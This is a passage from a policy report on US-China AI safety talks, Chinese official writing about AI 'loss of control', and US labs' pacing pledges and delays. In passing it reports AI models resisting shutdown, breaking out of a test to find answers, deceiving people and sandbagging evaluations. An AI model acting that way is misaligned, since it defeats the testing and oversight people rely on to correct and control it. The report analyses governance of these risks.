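People who hold the milder view see the same rivalry as McGuire. Both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both also value AI as a way to compete, so it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together", Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News. But many of the measures that would make AI safer would not weaken either country's competitive position. Each can warn the other of an accident, compare methods of testing models, or keep dangerous models away from terrorists while still building at full speed.

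In a proposal published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander accept the premise that Beijing dislikes arms control and design the talks around it. They want a modest exchange of technical practice that requires no negotiation. It would cover cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and AI systems that fail in use, but not export controls, policy on open models or Chinese access to American models. A Chinese official who suspects a trap would find little to object to, because the exchange would not limit anything China does.

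The Center for American Progress wanted more from the September talks. It thought Washington should begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, take questions from the Chinese side, and then ask outright whether Beijing was open to ways of pacing development. If both sides were interested, they should work toward five deliverables:

1. an "AI red phone" for sharing urgent safety concerns as they arise;
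2. a definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, meaning one that would require the two countries to slow down;
3. a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organizations, with a date for its next meeting, to compare how each country uses testing and restrictions to control the pace;
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and on keeping models under control;
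5. a joint statement in which Trump and Xi would express concern about loss of control and commit themselves to discussing pacing.

The definition is the cleverest item, because its wording comes from the Chinese side. The CCTV post that observers took to be Beijing's conditions asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The think tank would accept that distinction and use it to trigger a slowdown. It concedes that a government can always find ways to avoid agreeing on a definition. A government that did not want to slow down would have a reason to look for them.

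It would publish the alignment research even if China did not reciprocate. Chinese developers could build the findings into open-weight models, which people everywhere use, and a better method of controlling AI gives its owner no lasting advantage if someone else's system escapes control. The briefing on Hugging Face has a similar purpose. Toner argues that one "huge way to influence China" is for Americans to show honestly what they are observing and what they are doing about it. If McGuire is right that leaders need a fright before they accept limits, a candid account of someone else's accident is a much less harmful way to frighten them than a disaster in China.

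Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an alert channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the two governments scheduled a further exchange for November. These steps provide the red phone and something like the working group. But the dialogue Bessent described in November covers model testing and serious incidents, with no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The governments have taken up the measures that can work without discussing the pace of AI development.

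Before the September meeting, forecasters differed mainly in tone. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also includes advice not to count them out. Chen Xia, a columnist in China's Shandong province quoted by Asia Times, came closer to the outcome. Chen expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and nothing on the issues that matter most to China, such as access to technology.

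### How much common ground the documents show

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground more systematically. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that accompany new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, 430 in all. Two of the authors then independently graded how far the two countries' documents agreed on each topic. They rated a topic "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most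 of the evidence showed different understandings or priorities.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users who cannot find out how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
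| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement is strongest on topics such as product reliability, where neither government has to ask anything of the other. A slowdown depends much more on agreement about dangerous capabilities, where there are some large differences despite the "moderate" grade. Documents from both countries mention AI that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But a test by a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while Biden, in his 2023 executive order on AI, asked how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the internet. The difference matters for shared testing, because a model that refuses a question about nerve gas may pass the Chinese test while still having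 the knowledge that worries the Americans.

Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, and far more discussion of such systems in the American ones. The two sets of documents overlapped little on controls on inputs, which presumably include caps on computing power. Their four main proposals follow from this pattern. Officials would discuss testing for capabilities that affect national security, and how to keep advanced models from hostile groups. Standards bodies would handle commercial product safety, and an industry coalition on labeling AI-generated content would consider bringing in Chinese companies. The researchers leave compute thresholds, the closest thing to a slowdown on their list, to unofficial dialogues between experts.

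The comparison is dated on both sides. Much of the American material came from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. TC260 issued all three versions of its Framework after the researchers collected their documents, so the study probably understates how much Chinese officials now write about loss of control. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how consistently different readers would code the same passage. They also caution that the topics two countries already agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

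### A step toward a slowdown, or a substitute for one

The Center for American Progress makes the clearest case that small agreements lead to larger ones. It proposes a definition of a threat that could start narrow and expand, and a working group to discuss the pace of AI development. The analysts who spoke to ABC News expected less but also thought that modest steps could lead to deeper ties. Siddiqui and colleagues cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations while remaining enemies. McGuire accepts that a dialogue could build relationships and lay a foundation for later negotiations, but he does not believe that it would change Beijing's view of limits on its AI.

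Others want the small agreements for their own sake. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the talks should stay modest, and Beall would have the United States cooperate on AI weapons and runaway systems while it accelerates AI development. Some people who fear loss of control also favor measures of this size. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a camp that worries about models learning to deceive people and wants early-warning systems, incident reporting and information-sharing across borders. Its members think governments must build these before a catastrophe, because it may be too late afterwards.

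Shared testing is the most likely route from narrow agreements to an agreed slowdown. Governments that agree on how to measure a dangerous capability are closer to agreeing on what to do when a model has it. Bessent left some room for this in November when he said that the need to manage new areas of risk would grow as the technology advances, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Shared testing would also slow development only if failing a test had consequences.

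Small agreements can also make a slowdown less likely. A president with a hotline and a testing dialogue can point to them when voters are frightened of AI, and may feel less pressure to do anything harder. The measures also fail to address what advocates of pacing consider most dangerous. Thorbecke points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. The exchange on testing, as Bessent describes it, concerns models before their release. A company could take part in both and still use an unreleased model to design the next one.

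The history McGuire recounts gives little support to the idea that an alert channel for AI would lead to limits on it. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement and the test ban within months of each other in 1963, and McGuire attributes both to fear after the Cuban missile crisis. The test ban came too soon for the hotline to have built the trust behind it. If AI follows the same course, the alert channel will be useful in a crisis, but Washington and Beijing will agree to limits only after one.

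## What Chinese leaders and official bodies say about losing control of AI

Since 2024, Chinese official bodies have written about the danger of AI that people cannot stop, in firmer terms each year. If China's leaders already fear this, they might not need a crisis to persuade them to accept limits on AI. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming. The first wave of Chinese writing about ChatGPT gave them some reason to think so, as it raised dangers that don't involve losing control of AI. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, two academics whose paper CSIS translated, worried that chatbots would sway public opinion, expose government data, make crime easier and put many people out of work. Creemers concluded that the state's first priority was to manage threats to the regime, such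 as undesirable content.

### Xi Jinping and his colleagues

Xi's own words matter most. On July 17, 2026, he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that Xinhua printed in full, so this time outsiders do not have to rely on an official summary. In the speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance"), Xi (2026) made four proposals, the second of which was to take risk seriously. He wanted countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. Near the end he added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures to prevent loss of control.

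Xi could settle China's position by himself, so even one sentence from him matters. But he used the phrase "loss of control" only once and did not explain how people might lose control. He did not mention AI systems that build their successors or any threat to human survival. He spoke four days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, so he was not responding to that disclosure.

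All the specific pledges in the speech were about spreading AI. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 AI training places, build centers for AI applications with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and bring a weather-warning system to 30 countries. Xi also said China's aim at home was to let AI, a "thousand-li horse" (a legendary horse that can cover some 500 kilometers in a day), run both fast and steadily. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, had also compared AI to a horse, but he wanted to stop it from becoming a "runaway wild horse", according to MIRI.

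Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to the argument for pacing. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025, he said that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Most American advocates of pacing would agree that the race is a large part of the problem. Ding is the Standing Committee member responsible for science and technology, so he is well placed to act on the idea. But his remedy was rules that all countries would discuss under the United Nations, and such talks can go on for years while AI development continues. He also did not say which countries were reckless, and a Chinese official could use "reckless competition" to mean American export controls as easily as the speed of training runs.

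In an essay of September 13, 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This gives some support to the Center for American Progress' guess that Beijing worries most about American labs. However, Chen was describing a threat to computer networks, and he called for stronger AI security, which China can pursue without an agreement with anyone.

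### What changed in TC260's three frameworks

TC260's frameworks have less authority than a speech by Xi but are much more specific. The committee has also revised the same document twice, so readers can follow how its account of the danger has developed.

| Version | The danger TC260 described | How certain it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control | A possibility that TC260 could not rule out |
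| 2.0 (September 2025) | A sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first, before AI obtained resources, copied itself and sought power | Still a possibility, but TC260 added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | AI is learning, optimizing and recursively improving itself at an accelerating rate, which might take it beyond human prediction and control | A trend that has already appeared, with an outcome that TC260 leaves open |

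The most important change is that a danger once treated as hypothetical is now linked to signs in existing AI. In 2024 the danger was a hypothetical machine with self-awareness, which an official could dismiss as science fiction. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as something AI already shows signs of, though it does not predict that people will lose control. It lists this last among the new dangers, after automated cyberattacks and the spread of online risks into the physical world, and introduces it as a longer-term concern.

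According to MIRI, TC260's version 3.0 also lists disobedience and deception among the risks of the models themselves, and mentions industry reports of models that resist shutdown, break out of containment or deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging). MIRI is a campaign group and naturally picks out such passages, and a committee can mention a report without endorsing it. Still, sandbagging should worry Chinese regulators in particular, because they rely on testing models before release, and a model that can hide its abilities could pass.

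Concern about losing control of AI has not displaced growth as a priority. In its statement of principles, TC260 makes the innovative development of AI its "first priority", and describes preventing risk as the starting point and goal of its own work. The longest of the three appendices covers AI agents, which Chinese companies already sell, rather than self-improving models.

In the preface, TC260 also repeats one of Xi's sentences almost word for word and presents the Framework as a search for the right answers to four questions he asked in his Shanghai speech, the first being how people should get along with machines that have begun to think. Xi did not mention recursive self-improvement, but two months later TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, evidently thought the subject belonged in a document meant to carry out his instructions. This is the best evidence that some officials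 who work from Xi's general language about control give it a specific meaning, though it does not prove that Xi shares their view.

### An intelligence explosion in the Party's journal

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* published a stronger warning than Xi or TC260 had given. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is the runaway result of recursive self-improvement, but according to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the term, *zhineng baofa*, in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". Qing may therefore only have meant a period of very fast progress, but even on that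 reading the essay says AI might threaten human survival.

The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. Qing first lists deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and military systems that misjudge a threat and escalate a conflict, then introduces the warning as more alarming than any of these. Qing concludes from the whole list that no country can handle such risks alone.

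Sheehan's judgment that no comparably authoritative outlet had used such strong language about existential risk fits the other documents, but the idea was not new. After TC260 issued its second framework, the website of the CAC, a regulator, carried an expert's commentary on the new principle of preventing loss of control. According to The Straits Times, the expert said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and described a scenario of AI "breaking loose". The *Qiushi* essay later brought the idea to the journal that Party officials read for theory.

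It is unclear whether the essay gives the leadership's view or only the journal's. Qing copies Xi's Shanghai speech at length, sometimes without quotation marks. The passages on early-warning systems, on keeping AI under human control and on the misuse of "national security" are all Xi's, nearly word for word. The sentence about an intelligence explosion has no counterpart in the speech, and nothing shows that Xi agrees with what Qing added. But the editors of a Party journal would be unlikely to print something so striking next to Xi's words if they expected him to object. On November 27, eleven days later, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?") reprinted the first part of the essay, including the sentence about survival, on the journal's website. The editors had time to drop it if somebody senior had complained.

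The essay's remedies are more relevant to a slowdown than its warning. Qing complains that AI changes from day to day while countries spend years negotiating a single standard, so governments begin to deal with a danger only after it has spread. American supporters of pacing respond to the same mismatch by proposing to slow the technology, but Qing proposes speeding up governance, with better tools for detecting risks, tracing software flaws and spotting deepfakes, so that innovation and control advance together. Qing also says governments should leave industry reasonable room to experiment.

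Qing's essay also calls for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross. Qing names none, but a ban on training a certain kind of system could be one. But the essay recommends starting with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, because rival blocs cannot agree on much else. A negotiator who followed that order would reach frontier models last, which seems slow if Qing expects an intelligence explosion.

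### The scientists and how close they are to power

Some prominent Chinese scientists speak about the danger more bluntly than any official. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, said in June 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in the short or long term. In an interview the next year, he suggested that a superintelligence would see people as people see ants. MIRI says Xue Lan has similar fears, but quotes him only as saying that the world's AI agreements are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

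Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, ties the risk to relations between countries. Fu (2025), *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, is an account of her remarks at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In it, she recalls telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in Beijing in 2019 that the United States and China would find a way to control AI if they worked together with the rest of humanity. If they used advanced AI against each other, she said, the machines would be more likely to "gain the upper hand". Like Ding, she thinks rivalry makes the technology more dangerous. Her argument also suits Beijing, which can use it to blame Washington for any accident. In the same remarks, Fu called geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks from using AI and from developing it, and accused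 the United States of trying to block China's technological progress.

All four belong to CnAISDA, which Fu presented in Paris as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. She said that China had chosen a network over a single institute so that everyone could take part. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that the government also wanted to avoid choosing one institution as the winner. The paper draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, and concludes that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. The organization showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing frontier models, as the British and American institutes do, although several of its members run their own tests. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua University. One member, a research center under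 the industry ministry, has little to do with AI safety, and Singer and colleagues think it may be there to represent the interests of AI development.

CnAISDA's leaders have credibly claimed government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly how the organization relates to the state. They suspect that the Party backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Their proposed test was whether top leaders at the July 2025 World AI Conference would engage with frontier safety and make concrete commitments. Premier Li Qiang called there for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", which did not in itself commit China to anything. Xi attended in person a year later and spoke of forestalling loss of control. The group has therefore done well on the first part of the test, but China's leaders have yet to make concrete commitments.

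The scientists do have access to the Party's own newspaper. In January 2026 one of its commentators discussed superintelligence with Zeng in People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"). In April Xue, an adviser to the State Council, appeared with two other professors in People's Daily's *推动完善人工智能全球治理* (2026) ("Improving the Global Governance of AI"), part of a series on studying Xi Jinping's thought. The newspaper's editors would be unlikely to give such space to people whose concerns the leadership thought foolish or disloyal. But appearing there gives the scientists no power to decide policy, and Fu no longer holds her government post. These four exert influence by persuasion, so their views can help foreigners understand the debate but are a poor guide to what Beijing would sign.

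### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), from the characters for "lose" and "control". People also use this everyday word for a skidding car or a crowd that has got out of hand. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of it. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so anything that falls short of a writer's definition of control counts as loss of control.

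The meaning of "loss of control" depends on how a writer defines control, and most writers never define it. If a regulator thinks a chatbot is under control only when all its answers obey the law, a single forbidden answer about Taiwan is a loss of control. If control means being able to switch a system off, the chatbot is under control unless it resists shutdown, no matter how many rules it breaks. As one would expect, Zilan Qian found that Chinese authors define the term in many different ways.

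Chinese official sources use "loss of control" for problems of differing severity. In guidelines for AI agents issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. There the term probably means an agent that malfunctions or exceeds its permissions. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame for AI Possibly Getting Out of Control?") (Zhong, 2026), a commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website on July 24, uses the term in two senses. It first refers to Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will escape control completely, and then to OpenAI's models breaking out of their test, which the company managed to stop.

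The Chinese text of Xi's sentence about forestalling loss of control does not specify who might lose control, or of what, so its relevance to a slowdown depends on how it is read. If Xi meant agents that overstep their permissions and fakes that spread too fast to contain, he wanted the kind of measures China already uses, such as registration, testing and filters. Officials can improve those while developers build as fast as they like, so the sentence would not be evidence about a slowdown. If he meant systems that people could no longer correct or shut down, registration and filters would not be enough, and a worried leader might also have to consider slower development.

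MIRI quotes Xi's sentence first in its evidence but omits two clauses. In the full sentence, before mentioning loss of control, Xi asks for AI to keep to a beneficial direction and for regulators to judge precisely how much supervision is needed. With those clauses included, he seems to be listing a regulator's ordinary duties, which supports the milder reading. His demand elsewhere in the speech that AI always remain under human control supports the graver reading, as does TC260's decision to respond to him with a passage on recursive self-improvement. Xi may well have wanted a phrase broad enough for both. But even on the graver reading, he takes the speed of AI as given and asks for safeguards that keep up with it, so the sentence by itself does not amount to a Chinese offer to slow down.

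### Whether the warnings are only for foreigners

Many of the best-known quotations from Chinese officials about AI risk come from Davos, Paris and the UN, where sounding responsible has no downside and helps China present itself as a leader in global governance. Some skeptics would say that officials talk about the risk to impress foreigners, so the definitions hardly matter. If impressing foreigners were the only motive, officials would sound alarmed abroad and say little at home.

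Chinese audiences have heard the same warnings as foreigners, and sometimes starker ones. TC260 published the Chinese and English versions of its third framework in one document, with the same warning about recursive self-improvement in both prefaces. The harshest official language of 2026 appeared in Chinese, in a journal for Party members. Fu told a foreign audience in Paris she hoped people would "find a way to keep AI under control" if the great powers cooperated, while Qing told Chinese readers that models were already showing signs of escaping control.

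Other Chinese outlets also covered the subject for domestic readers. China Military Online, the armed forces' news site, headlined a video of Xi's speech *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* ("Xi Jinping: Ensure That AI Always Remains under Human Control"). On September 10, the Chinese news site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates the report's headline as a "Doomsday Warning" from a US researcher. The report included the researchers' caveat that the threat was not yet imminent. Qi's report, which made the charge of containment, appeared in Global Times in English. In this case, the warning was published for Chinese readers and the accusation for foreign ones, the reverse of what the objection predicts.

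The objection still has some force, because alarm can be useful at home as well. Qing's essay praises Beijing's World AI Cooperation Organization, and a danger that no country can handle alone helps justify such a body. *Qiushi*'s editors also know that foreign analysts read it closely. Publication in Chinese therefore shows that the Party is willing to let its own members believe in the danger, but not how far its leaders believe in it themselves.

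Domestic coverage also gives speed plenty of attention. A month after the Shanghai conference, the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, returned to Xi's speech in *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (2026), a headline about letting AI, a "thousand-li horse", run "fast and steady". Readers of this headline and readers of the armed forces' headline would form different ideas of what Xi had asked for, and could support either idea with his own words.

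Zhong's commentary on the OpenAI incident is the most revealing of the domestic texts because it appeared three days after the disclosure, before the summer's argument over pacing began. Zhong compares the model to a student who breaks out of an examination room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. He argues, as safety researchers often do, that a system can take hundreds or thousands of small steps, each of which seems harmless, and reach an outcome its designers never imagined. Zhong quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behavior onto machines, but Zhong sides with those who consider the risk real.

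Zhong then blames American policy for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and cites the incident as proof. Zhong also criticizes the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation. Zhong writes that the right response to the danger is "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI, but to govern it faster. Zhong does ask the world's leading AI companies, which in July 2026 were American, to proceed with caution and fit their models with guardrails. This is the closest thing to a call for a slowdown in any of these domestic texts.

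## How that awareness compares with US labs

Zhong addressed that request to companies whose chief executives describe the danger in far more detail than any Chinese leader has. A fair comparison also has to cover written rules and sacrifices, and include Chinese labs, since Beijing would have to slow them down.

### What people at the labs say

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. The essay appeared in September, before the Chinese foreign ministry's complaint about fear-mongering. He named losing control of AI first among the risks, ahead of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. The 1,386 employees who have now signed *Pacing the Frontier* also see a real risk that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control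 the results.

TC260 raised much the same possibility in its newest framework, so the two countries differ less over the idea than over who is willing to state it. The head of a leading US company states it under his own name, while in China a standards committee and an essayist state it and Xi uses only a general phrase.

Some people at the American labs also put numbers on the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, *AISN #81*. A LessWrong commenter, replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of "doom" at around 15% to 25%. That claim is second-hand, and people use "doom" for outcomes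 short of extinction. These figures are personal judgments that nobody can check, but they commit the speaker to a stated level of risk, and Chinese officials have not publicly offered any.

The same commenter explains how a person can believe such a number and keep building AI. A company might think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it builds the technology quickly, and 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then leave the work to the competitor and make disaster more likely. This reasoning holds only if the company is in fact safer than its competitors, and every company is inclined to think that it is. It also gives no reason to refuse a joint slowdown, which is presumably why people who reason this way ask governments for one.

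Some employees no longer accept this reasoning. The same newsletter reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. A Chinese engineer or official who thought the same of their employer would find it much harder to say so in public, so the lack of similar resignations in China is not evidence that people there are content.

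Critics outside Beijing also suspect the labs' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed slowing it. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the proposal. Musk's response is weak evidence of commitment, since outside reviewers had found two months earlier that his AI company, xAI, showed no evidence of having a meaningful safety team.

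In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is close to Bessent's, so the most outspoken American lab and the Treasury secretary largely agree on the question of a full halt.

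### Safety frameworks and weakened pledges

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company says which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, finds that these frameworks are fuller this year but sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to the decision whether to release the model.

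The most important part of a framework for a slowdown is the promise to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse this change, which the company made in the third version of its framework. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the grading panel, said in a comment published with the results that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That goes further than the record supports, since Anthropic had held back Mythos only a few months earlier, though that voluntary decision does not commit the company to holding back later models.

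Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that they would do so only alongside their competitors, including Chinese ones, and with checks on everyone, and that no company promised to go first. A Chinese official who said that China would stop only when the Americans did, and only with proof, would be taking the same position as the labs.

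On November 30 OpenAI made a more definite proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and labs would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They pointed to perplexity as a shared measure, which Pachocki had suggested a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

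Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of ten. The measure is attractive for an international agreement because labs in two countries could run the same calculation on the same text. But a model's skill at predicting text is only indirect evidence of its ability to attack a network or design its successor.

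In *People must remain in control of the future*, the blogger Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but neither of OpenAI's two principles contains a number, and Altman and Brockman write in the same piece that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, argues against requiring proof of safety before each step, because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis, under great pressure to let work continue, and would probably approve dangerous projects. Westover also thinks such a rule would act too late, slowing development only when the danger was already close.

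Amodei's November essay has a similar gap. He asks Congress for laws on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Anthropic has already brought in evaluators and given them roughly the same access as an employee. For the rest, the two companies are mainly asking for rules that would also bind their competitors. This is reasonable in a race, but the Chinese government can make the same request without changing anything at home.

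### What Anthropic's delay cost

In his November 30 essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed.

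Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of that lead over Chinese models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its research in the meantime, so it can keep finding better methods and apply them when training starts.

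Both figures can be right, since customers may well get Anthropic's next model six weeks late, which would cost the company money, while the date at which AI becomes dangerous barely moves. If so, the delay is more useful as evidence of the company's sincerity than as a safety measure.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend it. Forecasters have estimated the effect of each waiting period if companies applied it to every new model.

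| Waiting period | Lifland: delay until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland: delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that the effect is modest because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. They also note that Amodei hoped pacing would buy "an extra year or two", far longer than any of these delays. The two sets of estimates agree, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Lifland also stresses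 that the uncertainty is high.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50. After reading the second essay, Häggström raised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether the delay was a pause at all, since a lab that has just finished pretraining a generation of models may have other work for its computers anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to, which is a good argument for having them.

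The company's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, after falling below their offer price of $83 the week before, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the common assumption that shareholders would never let a lab slow down.

The other main example is OpenAI, which reduced some of its development in September. Anthropic had also lost a Pentagon contract by refusing the military unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute, but it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not loss of control. Two companies have therefore made sacrifices to address the risk of losing control of AI. Only one of those sacrifices has an estimated effect, which is a few days or weeks.

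### What Chinese developers promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organized by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed trade body. They promised to test their models for serious dangers by attacking them as an adversary would, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety bodies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out soon afterwards that these commitments closely resembled those of Western companies.

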